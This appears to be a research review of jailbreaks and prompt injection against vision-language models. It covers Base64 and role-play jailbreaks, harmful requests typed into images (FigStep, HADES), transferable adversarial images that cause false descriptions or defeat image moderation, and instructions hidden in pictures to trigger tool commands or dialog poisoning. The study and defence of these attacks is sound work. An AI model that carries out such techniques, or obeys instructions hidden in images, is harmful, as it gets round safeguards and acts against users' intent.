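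The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not cover everything the model can do. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. But its safety training probably contained few or no requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. Asking GPT-4 to open with agreement worked on 22% of requests, while asking it to open with "Hello!" worked on 6%. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules never worked. These controls support the competing objectives explanation, because only the content of the instruction changed.

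Results with Base64 support the other explanation, since the vulnerability appeared along with the ability to read the encoding. Base64 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the question.

The strongest attacks combined both principles. One succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. It did about as well on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked directly. An answer only had to be on topic to count as a success, so these figures measure how often the attack got past refusals, and the answers may have been useless.

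Training against a particular trick helped. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, and at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

### A request typed into a picture

*From LLMs to MLLMs*, a 2024 survey of jailbreaks, applies both explanations to models that read images. Pictures look like an obvious case of mismatched generalisation, since most early VLMs had learned to refuse requests from text-only training.

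*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest test of requests written into pictures. It reworded each forbidden question as the title of an unfinished list and typed it into a plain image, with a harmless text message asking the model to complete the list. The paper introduced SafeBench, a test set of 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, and tried each question five times on six open VLMs. A question counted as successful if any of the five answers broke the rules. People read all 66,000 responses. On average, 44.8% of the questions succeeded as text and 82.5% as pictures.

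That average combines very different results. MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, which had thorough safety training, went from 24% to 83%. The version built on an early 13-billion-parameter Vicuna rarely refused even before the attack, and went from 83% to 85%. CogVLM went from 8% to 87%, but its low starting point is misleading because it often replied to text-only questions that the image contained no such information, which counted as safe.

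Gong and colleagues also varied the parts of the attack on 50 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question as text | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's words as text | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| The question in a picture, with a request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The second and fourth rows contain the same words and differ only in where some of them appear. The large gap between them is good evidence for mismatched generalisation, at least for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

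The third row doesn't fit well with the simplest version of that explanation. If safety training just didn't cover pictures, LLaVA should have answered questions typed into a picture, but it answered none of them, fewer than when it received them as text. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers a refusal, whereas an unfinished list leads the model to complete it. That is close to competing objectives, and LLaVA's text-only results are consistent with this, since the list raised its rate from 32% to 60%. Still, some of the zeros may come from models that misunderstood the task.

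Gong and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups of vectors were clearly separate when the questions were given as text but overlapped when they were given as pictures. This suggests that the models read the words in the pictures without representing them as harmful. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every format, so this doesn't explain why FigStep worked on that model.

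FigStep also beat five text-only jailbreaks on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. On questions about illegal activity that the model refused as text, FigStep succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 52% for the best text attack, which used nested fiction. The optimised suffix succeeded 0% to 10% of the time depending on the topic, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same language model. Gong and colleagues ran the text attacks with the default settings of a public toolbox, so their comparison probably understates how well text attacks can work.

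Commercial models resisted FigStep better but were still vulnerable. It raised the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, and from 28% to 48% on the later GPT-4o. Because OpenAI had said that it used text recognition to look for harmful words in images, Gong and colleagues divided the forbidden phrase among several pictures. A filter that reads the pictures one at a time finds only meaningless fragments, but the model can put the phrase back together. This raised the success rates to 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

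### Harm divided between picture and text

FigStep puts the whole request into the picture, but an attacker can also move only the part that makes it harmful. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the key phrase of each question with a reference to an image, which showed the phrase as typed words, as a scene from an image generator, or as both. The test set has 1,680 questions in 13 categories, and each question comes with three pictures, for a total of 5,040 pairs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested 12 open models and used GPT-4 as the judge.

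For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 41% for plain text, 45% with generated scenes, 72% with typed words and 72% with both. The typed words therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase over plain text.

These averages understate the effect on seriously harmful requests. Five of the 13 categories cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where an answer can count as unsafe because it expresses a political opinion or lacks a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers in those categories 88% of the time without any attack. In the other eight categories, which include fraud, malware and physical harm, the combined pictures raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11% to 56%.

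A low attack success rate in this test didn't always mean that a model had refused the requests. IDEFICS, another open VLM, scored low because it produced text unrelated to the question. Liu and colleagues therefore counted refusals separately, and none of the models they tested combined a low success rate with a high refusal rate.

They also noticed that LLaVA-1.5 kept refusing when the picture was unrelated to the request. With random photographs, about 5% of requests for help with illegal activities succeeded, the same as with no picture. They hypothesize that a relevant picture makes the model rely on its visual training, which contained no safety examples, while with an irrelevant picture the response still depends mainly on the safety-trained language model.

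Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, got a different result. They wrote 750 harmful instructions in five categories and gave them to several models with no picture, with a blank picture and with a relevant harmful photograph. They then tested their own attack, HADES, in stages. HADES first moves the harmful keyword from the text into an image of the typed word, then adds a generated scene. A language model helps make the scene more harmful over several rounds. On open models, a last stage adds an image optimised with gradients. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful.

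| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction as text | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| With a blank picture | 54 | 23 | 4 |
| With a harmful photograph | 68 | 31 | 7 |
| HADES without gradients | 79 | 72 | 15 |
| HADES with gradients | 90 | not possible | not possible |

The blank picture carries no information or instruction, yet it doubled LLaVA-1.5's rate and raised that of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 0% to 23%. A likelier explanation than competing objectives is that these models had learned to refuse in conversations without images, and adding any image took them outside those conditions. It is unclear why random photographs had no such effect in Liu and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5, though the two groups used different requests and judges. The blank picture hardly affected GPT-4V, so adding vision doesn't inevitably create this weakness.

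Visual training may also undo a model's safety training, as Bailey and colleagues suspected of LLaVA. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic forgetting and says that it gets worse as developers retrain more of the model's parameters. Li and colleagues found some support for this. With harmful photographs, the fully retrained LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 68% of instructions, compared with 63% for a version with lighter retraining. But without a picture, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26%, slightly fewer than the 29% for the language model it was built on. It could still refuse text requests, but its refusals didn't carry over well to inputs with pictures, which again fits mismatched generalisation.

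Results from the separate stages of HADES show how much the attack depends on a model's ability to read text in pictures. Removing the keyword from the text, so that it appeared only in the picture, raised the attack's success rate on Gemini from 34% to 51%. It lowered the rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 66% to 58%, because that model read typed words poorly and sometimes took the request for a harmless one. Li and colleagues predicted that the attack would become more effective as models learned to read better. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly protected from Base64 attacks by its poor ability to read the encoding. GPT-4V is a counterexample, since it read well but gave harmful answers to only 15% of the instructions.

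Li and colleagues favour competing objectives as the explanation for why these attacks succeed. They sorted the successful attacks on Gemini and GPT-4V by the form of the reply, and in most cases the model followed the instruction without first reading out the typed word or describing the scene. They conclude that following instructions took priority over safety. This is weak evidence, because a model whose safety training had never covered pictures would reply in the same way.

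The attack by Shayegani and colleagues, which matched encoded vectors and reached an 87% success rate on LLaVA, also divides a request between picture and text, but hides the harmful half in the picture. An attacker can reuse a picture with many questions, or a question with many pictures. Once a model had given a harmful answer, it tended to answer harmful follow-up questions sent as text.

Gong and colleagues ran a version of this attack on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, using questions that the model refused as text. When the picture openly showed the harmful word, the attack succeeded 28%, 18% and 30% of the time on three topics. When an optimised picture hid the word, the rates were 32%, 20% and 30%. Optimising the picture seems to have done little more than disguise the word, which helps against a filter or a human reviewer. Dividing the request between picture and text is what got past the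 model's own safety training. The rates are all far below the 87% for LLaVA, perhaps because Llama 2's safety training was stricter than that of LLaVA's language model.

### Optimising the picture and the text together

Attacks can also combine optimised pictures with reworded text. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) first used gradients to compute a picture that made agreeable replies more likely, whatever the question. They then had a language model analyse each failure and reword the request, up to five times.

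On MiniGPT-4, harmful requests in the 13 MM-SafetyBench categories succeeded 37% of the time without an attack. Qi and colleagues' optimised pictures raised this to 44%, Liu and colleagues' pictures made from typed text and generated images raised it to 48%, and the combined attack raised it to 68%. For illegal activities alone, the combined attack raised the rate from 2% to 59%. Removing either the picture or the rewording lowered the combined attack's success rate. The comparison somewhat favours the combined attack, because only it could be adjusted after each refusal.

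Ying and colleagues attribute their result to competing objectives. The picture pushes the model to respond positively while its safety training pushes it to refuse, much as happened when Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin its answer with agreement. The parallel is reasonable, since the picture contained nothing about the harmful subject. However, safety training had also never covered optimised pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

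They also tested irrelevant pictures, whose effect is disputed, by pairing Liu and colleagues' pictures for one topic with questions about other topics. The average success rate fell to about 32%, below the 37% for no attack. At least on MiniGPT-4, an unrelated picture seems to have distracted the model rather than weakened its refusals.

The combined attack was less effective on models it had not been optimised for. Ying and colleagues sent 50 requests to each of four commercial models (Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot). Its success rate averaged 22.5 percentage points lower than when they transferred the attack between open models. They suspect that the companies had added further safeguards around the models.

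### What each explanation implies for safety training

If the main problem is mismatched generalisation, developers can reduce it by training models to refuse harmful requests in more formats, including images of typed text and requests divided between picture and text. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play suggests that such training works for the formats it covers. If the main problem is competing objectives, more examples of refusals will help less, because the conflict comes from what the developer is training the model to do.

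Wei and colleagues doubt that making models larger will solve either problem, because a larger model still has to balance helpfulness against refusal, and every new ability gives attackers another format to try. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, GPT-4V could reassemble FigStep's divided phrases, but its text filter could not recognise the words.

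Liu and colleagues found a hint that some models can recognise more harm than they act on. When they put a short reminder to refuse unsafe questions before each request, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 77% to 16% on a smaller version of their test. The reminder should have made little difference if the model could not connect the picture with the concept of a harmful request. Yet when Gong and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to check images for harmful instructions, FigStep's success rate stayed at 92%. The unfinished list may have influenced the model more than this instruction did, which would again be a case of competing objectives.

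The two explanations are useful but imprecise. Almost any successful jailbreak fits at least one of them after the fact, and Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. For pictures, the evidence for mismatched generalisation is stronger, mainly because the same words worked much better as an image than as text. Competing objectives help explain why the unfinished list worked when a direct question in a picture did not.

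Researchers were still using both ideas in 2026. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models and argue that combining images and text still creates weaknesses that let attacks easily get past safeguards built for only one of them.

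## Whether optimised images work on closed models (2023 to 2026)

The companies behind most widely used VLMs keep the weights secret, so an optimised picture threatens these models mainly if it transfers from surrogates. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues' pictures failed to transfer to BLIP-2. Results in later studies of closed and open models range from almost no transfer to 95% success on GPT-4o.

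Much of this disagreement comes from the studies' different goals. Some researchers tried to make the target model misdescribe a picture, while others tried to make it answer a forbidden request.

### Preparing a picture on several surrogates

An attacker who wants a false description can match encoded vectors, as Shayegani and colleagues did for jailbreaks, but on several encoders at once. Suppose *x*₀ is the original photograph and E₁ to E_N are public encoders. The attacker looks for the picture *x* that solves

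maximise (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x), Eᵢ(target)), with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the untargeted version, the attacker pushes the vectors of *x* away from those of *x*₀ and accepts whatever wrong description results.

An optimised image can work on an encoder the attacker has never seen because developers reuse public encoders, and because separately trained encoders learn to recognise much the same things. But each encoder also has quirks, and an image optimised on only one exploits its quirks as well as the shared features. Averaging over several surrogate encoders helps because the shared features add up while the quirks partly cancel.

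A rough calculation shows how much averaging gradients over several surrogates could help. Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal size, and the private parts are unrelated. The gradient from one surrogate then has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the target's gradient. Averaging over three surrogates raises this to 0.61, and adding more can't raise it above 0.71. If the shared part is tiny, a few extra surrogates barely help.

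A close match on the surrogate model is a poor guide to how well an image transfers to other models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, pictures optimised to match a text directly had a similarity to that text of 0.57 on one version of CLIP, compared with 0.31 for an image generated from the text. Pictures optimised to match the generated image scored only 0.30, but they transferred better to all six open VLMs tested. The 0.57 score probably came from quirks of the surrogate.

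That study used two public image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP, as surrogates and changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It measured how similar the replies were to the chosen text, but did not report a success rate. Transfer alone raised the average similarity score from 0.42 to 0.52 on MiniGPT-4, but only from 0.39 to 0.40 on LLaVA.

Querying the target helped more. The attacker makes small random changes to the picture, checks which ones bring the reply closer to the chosen text, and estimates a gradient from the results. This raised the scores to 0.61 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.54 on LLaVA. An attacker can also improve transfer by learning how the target preprocesses pictures or by training a surrogate on the target's answers.

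### Descriptions transferred, but jailbreaks did not (2023 and 2024)

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tried the untargeted attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time (*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*). Their surrogates were the image classifier ViT-B/16 and the encoders of CLIP and BLIP-2. They altered 100 photographs with a budget of 16 and counted an attack as successful only if Bard named the wrong main object, which it did for 22% of the altered photographs and none of the originals. In one case, it described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face.

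The same pictures succeeded 86% of the time on Baidu's ERNIE Bot, 45% on GPT-4V and 26% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat also rejected 30% of them because it detected the noise, so an attack with a budget of 16 can still be detected.

Using more surrogates seemed to help. Attacks using the best single encoder succeeded 5% of the time, those using pairs 10% to 15%, and those using all three 20%. But the comparison used only 20 photographs, so each photograph accounts for five percentage points.

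Dong and colleagues also tried optimising images to make three complete open VLMs produce a chosen sentence. These images fooled Bard only 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that the vision encoders of different systems are more alike than their language models. If so, jailbreaks should transfer worse than false descriptions, because a jailbreak has to change how the language model responds.

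In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs. They built 18 of these themselves, which made it easier to vary the encoder, the language model and the training. They set no perturbation budget. A jailbreak counted as successful only if Claude 3 Opus judged the answer both harmful and useful to someone with the harmful goal.

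Every picture jailbroke the model it was optimised on, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. Pictures optimised on eight VLMs together worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the huge number of possible images, which makes them easy to optimise on a known model, may also hurt transfer to an unknown one. They estimate that there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images, compared with at most about 10^100 possible suffixes of the kind that Zou and colleagues optimised. An optimiser may therefore find an image that exploits separate quirks in all eight models without finding a weakness they share.

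Attacks did transfer to some extent between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical components and one received extra training data, an image optimised on one raised the rate of harmful and useful answers on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model attacked. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image optimised after one pass through the data raised the rate to only about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Optimising an image on eight near-copies together made it almost as effective on most targets as on those eight.

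The exception was a near-copy whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. Even images optimised on eight surrogates didn't transfer to that model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends critically on how visual information enters the language model. This could also explain why sharing an encoder didn't help, since the projectors still differed.

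Niu and colleagues had earlier reported jailbreak pictures that transferred between open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the earlier study counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success. The study also gave no success rates for the same requests without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of that study's showcase examples without a picture, they got nearly the same harmful answer. At least part of the reported transfer was probably due to weak safety training rather than the pictures.

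Schaeffer and colleagues tested no closed models, and explicitly don't claim that transferable jailbreak pictures are impossible.

### Better false descriptions (2025 and 2026)

In 2025, attacks that make models give false descriptions became much easier to transfer to closed models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) began with pictures that had failed to fool closed models. Their perturbations had almost no recognisable detail, and the models often described the pictures as blurry or abstract.

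At each step of M-Attack, the attacker cuts out a random region of the picture, enlarges it, and adjusts the perturbation to move the region's vector closer to the target's. The region keeps changing, so the perturbation has to resemble the target at many positions and sizes. Without cropping, the picture matched the target more closely on the surrogates but transferred worst.

M-Attack also averages over three CLIP encoders, two of which divide the picture into smaller patches than the third. Small patches help with fine detail and large ones with overall structure. Using one encoder instead of three lowered success by about 40%.

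Li and colleagues used a budget of 16. They asked each closed model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the same test, the optimisation method that Dong and colleagues used on Bard succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o.

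The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with several keywords and checked how many appeared in GPT-4o's description. The description matched at least one keyword 82% of the time, at least half 54% of the time, and all of them 13% of the time. The attack changed what GPT-4o described in nearly every case, but the new description usually left out part of the target scene.

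*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three surrogates and budget but raised the threshold to 0.5. It tested 24 models with 1,000 source pictures. The table gives the success rates (%) of M-Attack and the paper's own method, O-Attack, on some of these models.

| Target | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 77 |
| Claude 4.6 | 43 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38 | 81 |
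| Grok 4.3 | 38 | 86 |
| Step 3.7 | 17 | 71 |
| Seed 2.0 | 13 | 49 |

Across ten frontier commercial models, M-Attack had an average success rate of 36% and O-Attack 77%. Two older attacks averaged about 2% and 1%, so unrelated pictures rarely pass the success threshold by chance.

O-Attack matches the target across several late layers of the surrogates, whereas earlier methods compared pictures only at the encoder's final layer. Nie and colleagues based this design on measurements of how similarly different layers represent the same 1,000 pictures and captions. They found that several late layers of CLIP carry matching information about pictures and text, and that some layers before the last resemble the encoder of an open VLM more closely than the final layer does.

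It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during optimisation, which makes each one behave like many slightly different encoders. Finally, it penalises pictures that match the target much better on some surrogates than on others. Without the random switching, the average success rate on six models fell from 81% to 71%.

Claude looked much more resistant than its competitors in 2025, when M-Attack succeeded only 37% of the time on Claude 3.7. The same attack succeeded 43% of the time on Claude 4.6, even under a stricter criterion, so whatever protected the older Claude models from images optimised on CLIP seems to have mostly disappeared. The success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4.5 to 29% on GPT-5.4, but this is harder to interpret because both the model and the threshold changed.

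Success still depends a good deal on the perturbation budget. Lowering it from 16 to 8 cut O-Attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 81% to 48%. At the lower budget, rates ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. In the 2025 tests, M-Attack with a budget of 4 succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.5.

The false impression also affected answers to specific questions about the original pictures, cutting average accuracy on the same six models from 61% to 16%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had found o1 about as vulnerable as GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning models reason only in text and use much the same vision components as other models. If so, longer reasoning may just elaborate on a wrong impression of the picture.

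False descriptions can also defeat safety measures without a jailbreak, because a model that misjudges a harmful picture can approve it without breaking a rule against helping with harm. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models often justified their verdicts by describing a harmless scene, such as a decorated kitchen.

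### A jailbreak picture from one surrogate (2026)

Progress on jailbreaks has been slower. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised one image for many requests on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their attack, UltraBreak, has no perturbation budget but restricts the image in other ways.

During optimisation, Cui and colleagues randomly moved, rotated and resized the picture, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This produced patterns resembling letters and other shapes. They argue that these patterns transfer to other models because developers often train VLMs to read text and recognise patterns. They also optimised the picture to bring the surrogate's output closer to the meaning of a compliant answer instead of its exact wording. This makes the optimisation less likely to get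 stuck and less dependent on the phrases one model tends to use.

A language model judged whether each answer satisfied the harmful request. On 315 questions from SafeBench, the average success rate on five other open VLMs rose from 41% without an attack to 71%. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests Zou and colleagues introduced, it rose from 6% to 52%.

These figures overstate the effect of the picture, because the attack also rewords the request and specifies how the answer should begin. For LLaVA-1.6, the rewording alone raised success on AdvBench from 21% to 91%, and the picture added only two percentage points. The picture mattered much more on models that refused the reworded text, raising success from less than 1% to 36% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 2% to 30% on GLM-4.1V.

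The results for closed models are much weaker. UltraBreak raised success from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging from the percentages, each test used only about 50 requests, so the attack gained five to seven successes per model. Chance could explain any one of these gains, but is less likely to explain all three. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests. They compared the full attack, which rewords the requests, with plain requests, so the rewording may account for some or all of the improvement.

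All three closed models are also small versions within their families. In tests on open models, transfer generally weakened as the target grew, so larger closed models would probably be harder to jailbreak this way.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a success rate.

| Study | Goal | Surrogates | Targets | Budget (of 255) | Measure of success |
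|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* | Chosen description | CLIP and BLIP | Six open VLMs | 8 | Similarity to chosen text, with no success rate |
| Dong and colleagues | Any wrong description | Encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2 | Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat, ERNIE Bot | 16 | Wrong main object |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | One, two or eight open VLMs | Other open VLMs | None | Harmful and useful answer |
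| Li and colleagues | Chosen description | Three CLIP encoders | GPT, Gemini and Claude models of 2024 and 2025 | 16 | Similarity above 0.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | Jailbreak | Qwen2-VL-7B | Five open VLMs and three small closed ones | None | Answer satisfies the harmful request |
| Nie and colleagues | Chosen description | Three CLIP encoders | 24 VLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | 16 | Similarity above 0.5 |

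The 95% success rate on GPT-4o is consistent with the failures of 2024, because Li and colleagues tested whether their images made the model describe the wrong scene. They never asked it to do anything forbidden, and a model that misdescribes an image can still refuse every harmful request.

The two jailbreak studies come closer to disagreeing, since Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer from eight surrogates and Cui and colleagues found a good deal from one. But Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that reliable transfer might require tighter constraints on the picture or a better optimisation method, and UltraBreak used both. When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints, success on SafeBench rose from 82% to 90% on the surrogate but fell from 60% to 27% on Qwen2.5-VL. An older attack they tested, which optimises a picture and a text together, succeeded on 98% of SafeBench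 questions on the surrogate but averaged 20% on the other open models, less than with no attack. The 2026 results therefore support the earlier finding for ordinary methods but show that it doesn't hold for every method.

One plausible reason why false descriptions transfer more easily than jailbreaks is that they have a target common to different models. To make a model report a market scene, an attacker can aim for the features of a real market photograph, which every competent VLM should recognise. No ordinary photograph makes every VLM abandon its refusals, so a jailbreak picture has no such target. Nie and colleagues' perturbations support this explanation because, when amplified, they show outlines of objects from the target picture. The letter-like patterns in UltraBreak's picture may also help it transfer, because many models recognise such shapes. However, none of the six studies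 measured both false descriptions and jailbreaks on the same closed model, so the explanation remains untested.

Optimising an image may not be worth the effort for someone who wants a forbidden answer. In Cui and colleagues' test on SafeBench, FigStep's pictures of typed text had an average success rate of 67% on the five open models, compared with 71% for UltraBreak, which uses optimisation. FigStep needs a new picture for each request, but anyone who can type text into an image can make one.

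## Instructions hidden in images that assistants and agents read (2023 to 2026)

In prompt injection through images, an attacker puts instructions in a picture, and an innocent user gives it to a model or lets an agent come across it. The picture might be an advertisement on a web page, the photograph in a job applicant's CV or a diagram in a software project. The attacker wants the model to mislead the user, or to use the user's email, files or money for the attacker's benefit. This differs from typing a forbidden request into a picture, where the attacker is the one using the model.

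In 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software security risks, described prompt injection mostly as jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules. By 2025, SC Media reports, OWASP's definition distinguished direct from indirect injection and covered models that combine text with images.

### Content to describe and instructions to follow

A VLM receives the user's question and the picture as one sequence of vectors, so it has to learn in training which instructions to follow. This would be hard even without attackers, because users often want a model to follow instructions in a document. For example, someone who photographs a tax form and asks for help filling it in wants the model to follow the form's instructions.

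In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, which didn't appear on the page but which software could extract as text. Both assistants noticed something peculiar about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text changed what they treated as the assignment, and because the sixth problem was harmless and the user had asked for answers to the quiz, their safety training gave them no reason to refuse.

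Deleting an email is a normal action for an assistant, and it is harmful only if the user didn't want it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* that their attack therefore doesn't violate safety alignment. To catch it, a model would need to know what the particular user intended, and general safety training can't teach it that.

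### Four ways to hide an instruction

The simplest method is to write readable words in the image and rely on nobody checking it. This takes almost no effort but works only if the model can read text in images.

An attacker can also write text in tiny type or in a colour close to the background, so that people overlook it. In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep demonstrated such an attack, called InkJect. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that the picture looked blank to a person but carried an instruction that could make a model create an extra administrator account.

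Another method exploits the resizing step before the encoder. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who alters only the pixels it keeps changes about 6% of the original but controls the whole image the model receives. Most software blends neighbouring pixels instead of picking one, but it gives some more weight than others, so an attacker can still target those pixels. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* describes how researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits used this to hide instructions that became legible only after an AI system had shrunk the image. The researchers built on 2020 work on image scaling from TU Braunschweig and got several AI products to leak data.

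In the last method, the attacker optimises a perturbation to the image, as in the jailbreaks of 2023, until the model produces the output the attacker wants. The picture contains no written instruction for a person or text-recognition software to find.

Some attacks don't fit these categories. NVIDIA found that a model can act on a rebus. Pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led it to write a program that prints "hello world", and similar rows of symbols triggered commands to read and delete files. A filter that looks for text misses these. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines a faint text overlay with an optimised perturbation.

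### The first demonstrations (2023)

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, an open model that also accepts sound, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They noted that even a chatbot without internet access is exposed, because its user will paste in pictures from elsewhere.

Writing the instruction in the picture didn't work on either model, and neither did trying to give the picture the same vector as the instruction's text. The second method failed because of the modality gap, and because PandaGPT's encoder compressed an entire picture into a vector the size of a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence. A picture that matched the instruction would also have lost its own content, and the user would have noticed that the model could no longer discuss the picture.

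So Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead used gradients to optimise the picture, making the model begin its reply with a chosen text. The text could be a phishing message, such as a lure to a malicious website, or an announcement that the model would follow some instruction from now on. Once written, the announcement becomes part of the conversation history, which the model processes before each reply. The model then tends to follow the instruction in later answers without further influence from the picture. The researchers call this dialog poisoning. In their examples, LLaVA talked like a pirate or kept mentioning cows while still describing the picture correctly.

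The user can read the announcement in the first reply, so the attack is hardly covert. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also set no limit on the perturbation, used the models' weights, and reported examples without success rates. They call the examples proofs of concept, which seems right.

Fu and colleagues wanted something a user wouldn't notice. Assistants use tools by writing a command in a fixed format. Surrounding software looks for that format, runs the command and removes it from the text the user sees. An attacker who can add one such command to an otherwise normal reply therefore leaves no trace in the conversation. Fu and colleagues looked for the perturbation δ that minimised

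−log p(command | reply, q, x + δ) − λ log p(reply | q, x + δ) + μ‖δ‖

Here *q* is the user's question, *x* is the original picture, and "reply" is the model's normal answer. Minimising the first term makes the command likely, minimising the second keeps the answer normal, and minimising the third keeps the perturbation small. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms. Like Bailey and colleagues, they summed this expression over many questions.

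They tested one open model, LLaMA Adapter, with three pictures and five commands. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained exactly the intended command, from the worst picture to the best.

| Command | Questions about the picture | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98 | 55–78 |
| Send a short email | 92–100 | 58–69 |
| Send a longer email containing a link | 0–100 | 0–56 |
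| Book a flight | 0–44 | 0–9 |
| Send the conversation to the attacker | 0–10 | 0–8 |

The abstract reports a success rate of about 98%, but that is accurate only for the easy commands. These figures are also the best of three runs, because results varied greatly with the random starting point. Taking the best run is fair here because the attack needs the model's weights, so the attacker can test on the same model.

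Sending the conversation to the attacker was hardest because the model had to copy the user's own words into a web address, so the output was different every time. Getting the model to output a fixed string is much easier. This is somewhat reassuring, since most attackers would probably want to steal data.

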